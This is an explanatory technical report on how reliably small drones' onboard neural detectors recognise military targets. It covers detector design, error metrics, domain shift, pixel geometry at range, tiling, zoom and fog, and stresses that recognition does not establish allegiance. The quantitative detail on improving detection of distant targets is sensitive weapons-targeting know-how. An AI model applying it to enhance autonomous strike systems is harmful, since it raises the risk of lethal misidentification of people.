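# Reliability of onboard automatic target recognition on small drones

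## What onboard target recognition does and how its errors are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each a class, such as "tank" or "person". On a small drone the sensor is usually a daylight or thermal camera, and the software runs on an onboard computer, so it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. Early radar operators learned to tell bombers from fighters by listening to the returned signal as sound. Engineers later automated the job by extracting features from the signal and comparing them with a library of known targets. Small drones now use neural networks, which learn features from labelled images instead of relying on features chosen by hand.

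### One frame through the software

For example, a drone approaching a road might record a video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in which a truck at the edge of a wood covers 60 by 30 pixels.

The computer needs the frame in digital form, but some drones carry analogue cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a captured Russian drone whose analogue camera signal must be converted before an Orange Pi 5, a single-board computer costing 120 to 150 dollars, can process it. Some packages also clean the image at this stage. Teledyne FLIR's Prism A-ISR, made for reconnaissance drones, removes noise and haze and stabilises the image in a cycle of about 10 milliseconds, according to the maker's figures in InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026).

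The image is then resized, because a detector, the model that draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a score, usually takes images of a fixed size. A common size is 640 by 640 pixels, which Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used for every model they tested in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. Fitting 1,920 pixels into 640 divides all lengths by three, so the truck shrinks to 20 by 10 pixels before any analysis starts.

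The resized image passes through the backbone, a stack of layers whose small filters respond to edges, textures and, in the deeper layers, parts of objects. The backbone outputs feature maps, which are grids where each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. A second block, the neck, combines the fine grids with the coarse ones. The last block, the head, turns the numbers into candidate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a 640-pixel image yields 8,400 candidate positions, one for each cell in three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. At each position the head predicts four numbers that define a box and one score for each class the model can recognize.

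A detector will produce boxes for the same truck at several neighbouring positions. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. YOLO26 can skip this step because its default head is trained to produce one box per object and outputs at most 300 boxes per image.

Suppose the surviving box has scores of 0.62 for "truck", 0.21 for "tank" and 0.09 for "car". The software labels it a truck with confidence 0.62 and compares that number with the confidence threshold, the score below which it discards a detection. A threshold of 0.25 would keep the truck, but a threshold of 0.70 would discard it, and later steps would get no record of it. For each frame, the software outputs a short list of the remaining labels, scores and box coordinates. The drone can draw these on the operator's screen or pass them to the flight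 controller, which steers to keep a chosen box in the centre of the view.

### Detecting, recognising, identifying

Military engineers distinguish levels of target acquisition, and the level a recognition system can reach determines what it can contribute to an attack. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005), a US Army report on how observers acquire targets through sensors, uses four levels. Detection means only that something in view makes the observer look closer. Classification tells a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, or a human from an animal. Recognition tells a tank from a personnel carrier. Identification gives the model, such as a T-80 or an M1A2. With people, recognition means noticing headgear or a long object held in two hands, and identification means seeing whether the object is a rifle or a rake.

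The Army's definitions from around 1992 treated a target's allegiance as part of identification. Self and colleagues removed it and stated that none of these levels confirms whose side a target is on. They added that telling combatants from non-combatants does not fit the hierarchy, because an observer must weigh several cues together with knowledge of the situation. The 2012 paper *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* notes that the NATO standard for rating thermal cameras assumes a main battle tank seen from the front, and that asymmetric conflicts offer no direct way to tell friend from foe.

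Manufacturers use "identify" more loosely than the Army does. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024), the ZIR module for first-person-view (FPV) attack drones "can independently identify enemy assets". Its maker claims a range of 150 to 800 metres and seven target types, though the published list names eight: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. In the Army's terms, sorting targets into these types is classification and recognition. A label such as "minivan" does not show whether the vehicle belongs to the enemy.

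How much recognition an attack needs depends on who picks the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose software takes control for the last 500 metres, and its maker treats flying to a target and choosing one as separate functions. With a last-mile lock, a person has already decided what the object is, and the software only has to stay on it. If the drone selects its own target, the software must also find the object and classify it correctly, and someone or something must still determine its allegiance and, for a person, whether the law permits the attack. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that Russia's V2U drone selects targets without human intervention, using an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. The claim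 comes from Russia's opponent in the war and includes no error rate.

### Two families of detector

YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once". Earlier two-stage detectors proposed regions of the image and then classified each one, which was accurate but slow. The first YOLO model, published in 2016, predicted boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass, and most real-time detectors in industry still descend from it. YOLO models rely mainly on convolution, a sliding-filter operation that almost every vision chip supports, so developers can easily move them between boards. Jocher and colleagues at Ultralytics, the company behind the most widely used versions, count 19 export formats, including one for Rockchip processors, which the Orange Pi 5 uses. Larger YOLO models are more accurate but slower, so developers tend to choose smaller ones for cheap drone computers.

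DETR, short for Detection Transformer, predicts the objects in an image as a set. The model holds a fixed number of "object queries", which are learned lists of numbers. For each query, it uses a mechanism called attention to weight information from every part of the feature maps, then outputs either one box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, which removes the need for NMS. The original DETR needed a lot of computation and was weak on small objects; RT-DETR, a later variant, reduced the computation enough for real-time use. Studies disagree on whether DETR models suit drones. *SFFNet* (2026), which proposes a convolutional detector, reports that DETR variants do notably worse on VisDrone, a collection of drone images of Chinese cities, and attributes this to the loss of fine detail. *UFO-DETR* (2026), which proposes a transformer detector,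 reports that RT-DETR balances speed and accuracy better. Liezenga and colleagues, who were not proposing a new model, found that RT-DETR performed best of the eight model families they ran on military images. The two families are also becoming less distinct. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review they updated in September 2026, describe plans for YOLO27 in which the medium and large models adopt DETR-style queries while the two smallest stay convolutional. YOLO27's results were preliminary at that date.

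### Counting the errors

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the hand-drawn box around the truck is 20 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 5 pixels too far right, the boxes share 15 × 10 = 150 pixels and together cover 200 + 200 − 150 = 250, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as a match if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but not if it requires 0.75. Each real object can match only one detection, and if several qualify, the one with the highest confidence counts, as *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) explains. Unmatched detections are false positives, and unmatched real objects are false negatives.

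Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, or true positives divided by all reports. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports, or true positives divided by all real targets. Testers often also report false alarms per image, the number of false positives divided by the number of images.

An invented test uses 20 images containing 12 tanks, 10 trucks and 18 civilian cars, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. Every box that lands on an object overlaps it enough to count.

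| What was there | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as car | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (12) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck (10) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Car (18) | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| No object | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

This is a confusion matrix. The "tank" column contains 16 reports, of which 10 are right, so precision is 10/16, or 62.5 per cent. The "tank" row contains 12 tanks, of which the detector found 10, so recall is 10/12, or 83 per cent. The six false tank reports over 20 images make 0.3 false alarms per image. Three were bushes or shadows, two were trucks and one was a civilian car, but precision counts them all alike. The bottom right cell is empty because an image has no countable number of places where a detector correctly reported nothing (true negatives). *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) gives this as one reason that precision and recall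 leave out true negatives. A claim that a detector is "95 per cent accurate" therefore needs to define accuracy.

Now move the threshold and count the tank reports again.

| Threshold | Tank reports | Correct | Precision | Recall | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | 11 | 44% | 92% | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 10 | 62.5% | 83% | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 58% | 0.05 |

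All three rows show the same model at different thresholds. A user who wants to miss few tanks can set the threshold low, but more than half of the reports will then be wrong. Raising the threshold leaves few wrong reports, but the model then misses five tanks in twelve.

Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off in one figure by averaging precision over all levels of recall, which gives the area under the curve of precision against recall. With the three points above, the area is 7/12 × 0.875 + 3/12 × 0.625 + 1/12 × 0.44, or about 0.70, so AP is roughly 70 per cent. A real calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes. Most developers quote results on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that COCO also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.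 Papers write this as mAP@0.5:0.95, and write mAP@0.5 for the more lenient version that uses only the 0.5 requirement. On the strict version, YOLO26 scores from 40.9 per cent for its smallest model to 57.5 per cent for its largest. Ultralytics gives 40.1 to 56.9 per cent when the models run without NMS.

### Why mAP is not a hit rate

The chance of hitting the target can be higher or lower than the 57 per cent figure.

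The strict score partly measures how tightly the box fits. The truck box with an IoU of 0.6 fails seven of the ten COCO requirements, though its centre still lies on the truck and a drone steering for it would be on course. A drone also sees its target in many frames. If the detector above, with recall of 58 per cent, missed a tank independently in each frame, it would miss five times in a row about once in 80 tries. Real misses are not independent, because a tank half hidden by trees in one frame is usually half hidden in the next, so repeated frames help less than this, by an amount that depends on the scene. False alarms also accumulate over frames. A hit also depends on things that no detector score covers, such as whether the tracker keeps track of the object, how the airframe handles in wind and the fuze.

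A drone in flight also runs at one threshold, whereas AP averages over all of them. A detector that finds half of the tanks and never raises a false alarm has an AP of 50 per cent, and so does one that finds all of the tanks but is wrong in half of its reports at every threshold. If drones attacked on these reports alone, those with the first detector would miss half the tanks, while those with the second would make half their attacks on something else. *One Metric to Measure them All* shows the same problem with three sets of detections that share an AP but have very different curves. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) adds that AP does not suggest which threshold to use and is insensitive to the confidence scores themselves. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and hence the AP, unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.25 then removes every detection that used to score below 0.5.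 *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) finds a similar limitation for models that also estimate how uncertain a box's position is, because two models can give very different uncertainty estimates and have identical mAP. Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, therefore needs a separate test.

The chance of hitting the right target is even less closely related to mAP. Precision measured in a test applies only to that test's mix of objects, and it falls when real targets make up a smaller share of the objects in view (a lower base rate). The choice of classes also matters. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s, and a detector that labels every one "tank" is scored as correct whether the tank is friendly or hostile.

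### Domain shift

All of these numbers measure performance on particular images. Domain shift is a difference between the training images and the images encountered in use that lowers performance. It is usual for military drones because most public training images show civilian life.

Liezenga and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and a group of European defence firms and institutes, tested how well models trained on civilian images recognise military targets. They ran six generations of YOLO and two DETR variants, most of them trained on COCO, on a new military dataset called STORE. It holds 3,316 frames from France and Norway, showing people, civilian cars and vans, and armoured vehicles such as T-72 tanks, some of them behind trees or in rain. Because the dataset is closed, no public model could have trained on it. The task was easy by military standards because the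 testers merged tanks, trucks and cars into a single class, "vehicle", alongside "person". Even so, the best model, RT-DETR, only approached an average precision (AP) of 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground. Further training on VisDrone improved the results from the air and worsened them from the ground. They conclude that training on images from the intended setting is "still crucial". The aerial part of STORE is only 654 frames from one French site, and the study did not test a model trained on military images, so it does not show how well one would do.

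Vehicle detectors trained on aerial images of one region do poorly in others, even though the target class is the same. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, lists road layouts, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle among the causes. Adding synthetic images that imitate the new region to the training data raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. Infrared images vary in similar ways, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points to substantial shifts both between and within datasets.

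Domain shift also makes a previously chosen threshold unreliable. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports tests of detectors trained on one thermal dataset and run on others at a fixed threshold of 0.25. The targets were drones, so the figures do not transfer to trucks or people, but the pattern is instructive. On one dataset, the false discovery rate, the share of reports that are wrong, was 3 per cent for a detector trained on that dataset and 76 per cent for detectors trained on other datasets.

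## Detecting small and distant targets with a drone's camera

The size of an object in an image shrinks in proportion to its distance from the camera:

pixels across the object = object size × focal length in pixels ÷ range

A camera's focal length in pixels equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view has a focal length of 960 pixels (960 ÷ tan 45°). A vehicle 7 metres long, seen from the side at 500 metres, therefore spans about 13 pixels (7 × 960 ÷ 500). A person 0.5 metres wide spans about one pixel at the same distance.

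The detector receives even fewer pixels because the frame is resized to 640 pixels, which leaves 4.5 pixels for the vehicle and a third of a pixel for the person's width. The table gives sizes in pixels for the same camera, in the recorded frame and in the resized image.

| Range | Vehicle, 7 m long | Person, 1.8 m tall | Person, 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 13.4 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 0.3 |
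| 200 m | 33.6 / 11.2 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 0.8 |
| 100 m | 67.2 / 22.4 | 17.3 / 5.8 | 4.8 / 1.6 |
| 50 m | 134.4 / 44.8 | 34.6 / 11.5 | 9.6 / 3.2 |

The COCO benchmark counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. The vehicle is 32 pixels long at 210 metres in the recorded frame and at 70 metres in the resized image. A drone approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) flies those distances in 7 and 2.3 seconds. But the vehicle is only 2.5 metres high, so its box is only 11 pixels high at those distances and still counts as small. The box reaches the area of a 32-pixel square at about 125 metres in the recorded frame and 42 metres in the resized image, which is 4.2 and 1.4 seconds before impact.

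Claimed ranges need checking against this geometry. The ZIR module's maker claims a range of up to 800 metres. At that distance, a 7-metre vehicle spans 8 pixels on the camera above, or fewer than 3 after resizing. To recognise vehicles that far away, a module must have a lens with a narrower field of view, or pass the detector a larger image or a crop.

### The Johnson criteria

Long before neural networks, military engineers studied how much detail an observer needs to make out a target. In the late 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, had volunteers look at scale models of military targets through image intensifiers. He compared their success at making out the targets with the finest pattern of dark and light bars they could see through the same equipment.

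His results give the number of cycles (pairs of one dark and one light bar) across the target at which observers succeed half of the time. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list 1 cycle for detection, 1.4 for judging which way the target faces, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so these correspond to about 2, 3, 8 and 13 pixels. If the critical dimension is a vehicle's height of 2.5 metres, the camera above provides the 8 pixels for recognition at 300 metres, or at 100 metres after resizing.

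In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, extended the criteria to other probabilities. If r is the number of cycles on the target divided by the number needed for 50 per cent success, an observer with unlimited time succeeds with probability

P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

The probability of recognising a target falls steeply with distance. An observer who recognises a vehicle half of the time at 300 metres would do so 94 per cent of the time at 150 metres and 11 per cent of the time at 600 metres.

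Johnson knew that his figures would change with viewing angle and contrast, and he meant them as a rough guide for his own branch. Engineers adopted them widely anyway, often as a rule that detection takes four pixels. Sjaardema and colleagues collect the later evidence against using them so simply. The criteria are too optimistic when contrast is low relative to noise, and observers vary in skill. In a 1969 experiment on reading symbols, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. The criteria also describe human observers, and neural detectors need more pixels than the criteria specify to detect a target.

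### How a network loses small objects

A detector's backbone repeatedly halves the width and height of its grids. In most YOLO models, the finest grid that the head uses has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels of the input, a stride of 8. The coarser grids have strides of 16 and 32. *SDD-YOLO* (2026), a paper on spotting drones from the ground, notes that a target of 8 by 8 pixels shrinks to a single cell of the finest grid. The vehicle at 500 metres covers about 4.5 by 1.6 pixels after resizing, or one ninth of a cell, so the values in that cell mostly reflect the ground around it.

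Small objects also contribute less to training. Many detectors learn from an object only at grid positions whose centres lie inside its box, and a tiny box may contain no centre. In *When Does a Stride-4 Prediction Level Help a Pretrained YOLOv10*, Nayeem, Taranum and colleagues (2026) calculated that under this rule 16.6 per cent of the training objects in VisDrone would have no usable grid position at an input of 640 pixels. The Ultralytics software relaxes the rule by enlarging very small boxes during training.

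Most public evidence about small objects in drone images comes from the VisDrone dataset. A team at Tianjin University collected its 10,209 still images and 263 videos over 14 Chinese cities, in varied weather and light. The labels cover ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, vans, trucks, buses and motorbikes, but no military objects. Nayeem and colleagues put the share of objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels at 60.5 per cent, while *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) puts it at 68 per cent. When the images are resized to 640 pixels, the median object measures only 10.7 by 11.4 pixels.

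Compact models perform poorly on it. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, Farooqui, Taha and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10n, the smallest model of its generation, and measured an mAP@0.5 of 31.8 per cent. Its AP was 73 per cent for cars, which are numerous, but 33.5 for pedestrians and 28.4 for trucks. They estimated that missed objects lowered mAP by 12.3 points, background mistaken for an object by 8.1, and correctly located objects given the wrong class by 3.8.

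Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, plotted recall on VisDrone against the size of objects in the network's input. Below about 6 pixels, the detectors found almost nothing. The curve was the same at every input resolution they tried, so recall depends on how many pixels the object covers in the input. With the camera above, the 7-metre vehicle shrinks to 6 pixels long in the resized image at about 370 metres, and a standing person shrinks to 6 pixels tall at 96 metres.

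### Blur, steep views and partial cover

Pixel counts hold only if the image is sharp. If the camera moves while the shutter is open, each point smears into a streak. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (Hu, Huang and Ishikawa, 2026) lists fast manoeuvres, vibration and panning as the usual causes on drones. At long range, rotation causes most of the blur. A drone turning at 100 degrees per second rotates by one degree during an exposure of one hundredth of a second. This shifts the image by 17 pixels on the camera above, which is more than the length of the vehicle at 500 metres. Sideways flight at 30 metres per second shifts a target at that distance by only about half a pixel during the same exposure.

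Software can restore some detail, but drone blur is hard to reverse. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) explains that a drone moves and rotates at the same time, so the streaks differ between the centre and edge of the frame and no single correction sharpens the whole image. Hu and colleagues report better detection after sharpening frames with a diffusion model, a network that reconstructs an image in repeated small steps. Diffusion models need a lot of computation, especially at high resolution, so the method uses a lower resolution when the drone is flying smoothly.

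A steep view hides the shapes that people and detectors rely on. From directly overhead, a standing person is a patch about half a metre wide instead of a figure 1.8 metres tall. At 100 metres, the person spans 5 pixels in the recorded frame instead of 17, so the image is unlikely to show a weapon or raised hands. Vehicles keep their length but lose their side profile. *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that similar classes are persistently difficult to tell apart from overhead, and that detectors cannot resolve this from single images.

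Whether a target is partly hidden may matter as much as its size. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects from VisDrone, recall fell by only 0.03. Recall was a further 0.09 lower for objects that were already that small in the original images. The team attributes this gap to small objects often being partly hidden and crowded together. In one street scene that Farooqui and colleagues examined, the compact model missed 8 of 23 pedestrians. A version modified for small objects still missed 3, because other people blocked them from view.

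### Military targets: the STORE benchmark

Liezenga and colleagues measured how size affects the detection of military targets in STORE, a dataset of 80 videos with 10,683 labelled objects, about half of them people and half vehicles. The 654 aerial frames come from France, and the 2,662 ground-level frames come from a test site near Kongsberg in Norway. The researchers tested each of the eight model families as released, and again after further training (fine-tuning) on VisDrone.

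The table shows the largest or best version of each family. Each cell gives the released model's score and then the fine-tuned model's, in per cent. The air and ground columns give AP at an IoU of 0.5. The columns for small and large objects combine both views and give a stricter measure, AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Model | From the air | From the ground | Small objects | Large objects |
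|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 15.4 → 18.5 | 22.6 → 13.1 | 3.2 → 4.9 | 58.9 → 24.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 13.6 → 16.5 | 25.3 → 14.7 | 6.4 → 6.5 | 52.9 → 22.3 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.6 → 19.1 | 23.1 → 14.3 | 6.2 → 6.7 | 50.4 → 22.6 |
| YOLOv10 | 13.5 → 18.8 | 22.3 → 12.9 | 5.8 → 6.7 | 50.9 → 23.0 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 → 18.8 | 26.7 → 10.6 | 7.4 → 6.1 | 53.4 → 16.1 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 → 19.2 | 28.3 → 14.6 | 7.9 → 6.7 | 55.2 → 33.0 |
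| RT-DETR | 18.7 → 25.8 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 7.7 → 8.1 | 54.9 → 39.7 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 → 23.4 | 26.2 → 19.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 | 50.9 → 36.1 |

The released RT-DETR had the highest AP over all frames, 29.3 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. A smaller RT-DETR had the highest score from the air, 27.1 per cent, after fine-tuning. No model reached 10 per cent on the strict measure for small objects seen from the air, with or without fine-tuning. The same models, as released, scored above 50 per cent on large objects.

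Fine-tuning on VisDrone more than halved the scores of five of the six YOLO models on large objects and changed their scores on small ones by less than two points. An attacking drone meets both sizes in one flight, because its target starts as a few pixels and ends up filling much of the frame. A model tuned for the start of the approach could therefore do worse near the end, although STORE contains no attack runs to test this.

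The scarcity of military training images probably lowered these scores, while the merged "vehicle" class raised them. The aerial and ground frames come from different sites, so the effect of the view can't be separated from the effect of the place. Resizing every image to 640 pixels, the only input size the testers tried, may have caused some of the failures on small objects.

Some hand-drawn boxes included the gun barrel, while the models boxed only the hull, which also lowered the scores. If the barrel makes the box 30 per cent longer, a perfect box around the hull has an IoU of 0.77 and fails four of the ten strict requirements. Slight errors reduce IoU most for small boxes. A box 10 pixels wide that is 2 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.67, while the same error on a 60-pixel box gives 0.94. Liezenga and colleagues suggest adding lower IoU requirements, which might give higher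 and more relevant scores. But loose boxes cannot explain all of the poor results, because AP remained below 30 per cent even at an IoU of 0.5.

### Larger inputs and finer grids

The simplest remedy is to shrink the frame less before it enters the network. However, computation grows with the number of pixels, so doubling the input's width and height roughly quadruples the computation. Another option is to add a finer grid with a stride of 4, so that an 8-pixel object covers two cells in each direction instead of one. Nayeem and colleagues compared the two options by training YOLOv10n on VisDrone with the same recipe each time. The table shows strict AP on test images, with billions of arithmetic operations per image in brackets.

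| Input width | Standard model | With stride-4 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.09 (6.6) | 15.77 (13.7) |
| 896 | 18.16 (13.0) | 18.74 (27.0) |
| 1,280 | 22.45 (27.1) | 22.32 (55.6) |
| 1,536 | 23.89 (39.7) | not tested |

The finer grid helped at 640 pixels but not at 1,280. At about 13 billion operations, the standard model with an 896-pixel input scored 2.4 points higher than the modified model with a 640-pixel input. Each result at 1,280 pixels and above comes from a single training run, so small differences there mean little, but the advantage of a larger input is much bigger than the variation between runs.

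Earlier results looked more favourable because researchers compared models at a fixed input size. Farooqui and colleagues gained 1.3 points of mAP@0.5 at 640 pixels by adding a stride-4 grid and dropping the coarsest one. Their full design, with three other changes, gained 3.3 points, but it ran at 24 frames per second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, against 32 for the standard model. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) reports that a finer grid improved the strict AP of YOLOX-Nano, an even smaller model, on small objects by 31 per cent in relative terms, but only to 3.9 per cent.

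Larger input images also take longer to process on a drone. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of calculations, the standard YOLOv10n at 1,280 pixels would take about 130 milliseconds per frame on the Orin Nano, or roughly eight frames per second. At that rate, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel almost 4 metres between detections.

### Cutting the frame into tiles

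Tiling, also called sliced inference, cuts the frame into overlapping squares, runs the detector on each and merges the results. Eight tiles of 640 pixels, overlapping by about 200, cover a 1,920 by 1,080 frame without shrinking it. The vehicle at 500 metres keeps its 13 pixels, but the detector has to run eight times, which would take about a quarter of a second on the Orin Nano at the speed Farooqui and colleagues measured for YOLOv10n.

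Most studies that report large gains from tiling compared it with a single pass over a heavily shrunken image. Becker and colleagues compared it with single passes at higher resolution. On VisDrone, YOLOv10s scored a strict AP of 38.5 per cent with one pass at 2,048 pixels and 35.0 per cent with a 1,280-pixel pass plus tiles. Adding tiles to the 2,048-pixel pass raised this score to 38.9 per cent but slightly lowered the score on separate test images. It also increased the time per image from 9.6 to 50.8 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. VisDrone images are typically only about 1,360 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 2,048 adds no detail, but it spreads each object over more grid cells, which evidently helps by itself.

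Tiles did help on DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide with up to ten thousand objects. Becker and colleagues could not train a single-pass model at full resolution because the graphics card ran out of memory. Tiles with a better method of merging the results scored 4.3 to 5.6 points higher than the best single pass at 2,048 pixels, but took about five times as long to process with YOLOv10s. A drone with a 1,920-pixel camera is closer to the VisDrone case, although a cheap onboard computer may run out of capacity much earlier than a desktop card. Becker and colleagues recommend tiles for offline analysis of large images and a single high-resolution pass where speed matters.

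Tiling can also increase false alarms and reduce accuracy on nearby objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested it on images with drones as the targets. AP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 13.3 to 31.2 per cent for the smallest drones but fell from 85.5 to 66.1 per cent for large ones, which the tile borders cut into pieces. The share of wrong reports rose from 23.5 to 42.6 per cent. These figures do not transfer directly to ground vehicles, but tile borders also cut up other objects larger than the overlap. A drone that uses tiles at long range would need to stop relying on them as it closes in.

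### Using several frames

Video shows a moving object changing position against its background, which a single frame cannot. But the drone also moves, which shifts the background between frames. In *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection*, Wang and Zhang (2026) align earlier frames with the current one by matching background features. They then subtract the frames, over intervals of one and five frames, and mark the areas that still differ. The detector gives those areas extra weight.

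On VisDrone's videos, this modification raised the AP of YOLOv8n at an IoU of 0.5 from 22.8 to 25.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs whose scores varied by more than a point. The complete system ran slightly slower than the standard model on a Jetson Orin Nano, at 36.8 frames per second against 40.8. But at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4, the kind of setting a drone would use in flight, it found slightly fewer objects (28,051 against 28,280). It missed about a fifth of the objects that the standard model detected, though it found others that the standard model missed.

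The alignment treats the scene as flat. Wang and Zhang warn that it fails in low flight, when trees and buildings at different distances shift by different amounts and leave false traces of motion. The method also offers little help with stationary targets, such as parked vehicles, because they leave no trace.

A simpler approach feeds several frames into the network together. *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025) finds that this improves small models most. Even with seven frames, it adds less than 0.1 per cent to the number of parameters in YOLOv7-tiny. The tests used crowd and boat videos, however. When Wang and Zhang gave YOLOv8n two unaligned frames from drone video, AP rose to 24.2 per cent, a gain about half that of their own method, and speed fell to 33.7 frames per second.

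### Zoom

Zoom puts more pixels on a target without requiring a larger network. Cropping is the form that requires the least computation. Passing only the central 640 by 640 pixels of the 1,920-pixel frame to the detector increases the vehicle's length from 4.5 to 13 pixels in a single pass, but reduces the detector's view from 90 to 37 degrees. Because a person or another system must first decide where to look, cropping better suits a drone whose operator has already pointed at the target than one searching for its own.

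A longer lens adds real detail. Narrowing the view from 90 to 30 degrees raises the focal length from 960 to about 3,580 pixels, so the vehicle at 500 metres spans 50 pixels in the recorded frame and 17 after resizing. The camera then covers a strip about 270 metres wide at that distance instead of 1,000 metres, so a search takes proportionally longer. The longer lens also magnifies motion blur, and the one-degree turn smears an object over about 63 pixels instead of 17. The drone therefore needs a steadier camera or a shorter exposure, and a shorter exposure needs more light.

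## Fog, rain, snow, dust and smoke

Pixel counts describe what a camera can record in clear air. Water droplets, snowflakes, dust and smoke scatter light, so less light from the target reaches the lens, and scattered daylight from other directions adds a pale haze to the image. Zooming in does not solve this, because a longer lens magnifies the haze along with the target.

Most fog simulations use one formula for the brightness I of a pixel:

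I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−σR)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and R is the distance to the object. The extinction coefficient σ is the rate at which the air removes light per metre, and t is the share of the light that gets through. For an object against the sky at the horizon, which has the brightness A, the formula reduces to a law for contrast:

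C = C0·exp(−σR)

C0 is the object's contrast up close. Visibility, V, is traditionally the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains. The natural logarithm of 0.02 is −3.912, so V = 3.912 ÷ σ. If visibility is 1 kilometre, σ is 0.0039 per metre, and a target at 500 metres keeps exp(−1.956), or about 14 per cent, of its contrast. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses a 5 per cent limit, which gives V ≈ 3 ÷ σ and leaves 22 per cent at 500 metres for the same visibility. A quoted visibility is therefore hard to interpret without its limit. The table uses the 2 per cent limit and shows how much contrast remains at each distance.

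| Visibility | 500 m | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km (haze) | 68% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 1 km (fog begins) | 14% | 46% | 68% | 82% |
| 500 m | 2% | 21% | 46% | 68% |
| 200 m | under 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 38% |

A drone usually sees its target against the ground, which is darker than the fog. Suppose a tank has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the field around it 0.3 and the fog 0.8. From 500 metres away in 1-kilometre visibility, the tank appears at 0.715 and the field at 0.729. On a camera with 256 brightness levels, the gap between them shrinks from about 25 levels to fewer than 4, a difference that camera noise and video compression can easily hide.

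### How the obscurants differ

Fog fits the formula best because it forms a fairly even veil. Its droplets scatter all colours about equally, so it looks white or grey. But fog often lies in layers. In *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*, van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) recorded conditions over dunes ranging from low haze over part of the scene to complete cover. If the fog layer is 20 metres deep, a drone flying at 100 metres looks through only about 100 metres of fog to see a ground target 500 metres away.

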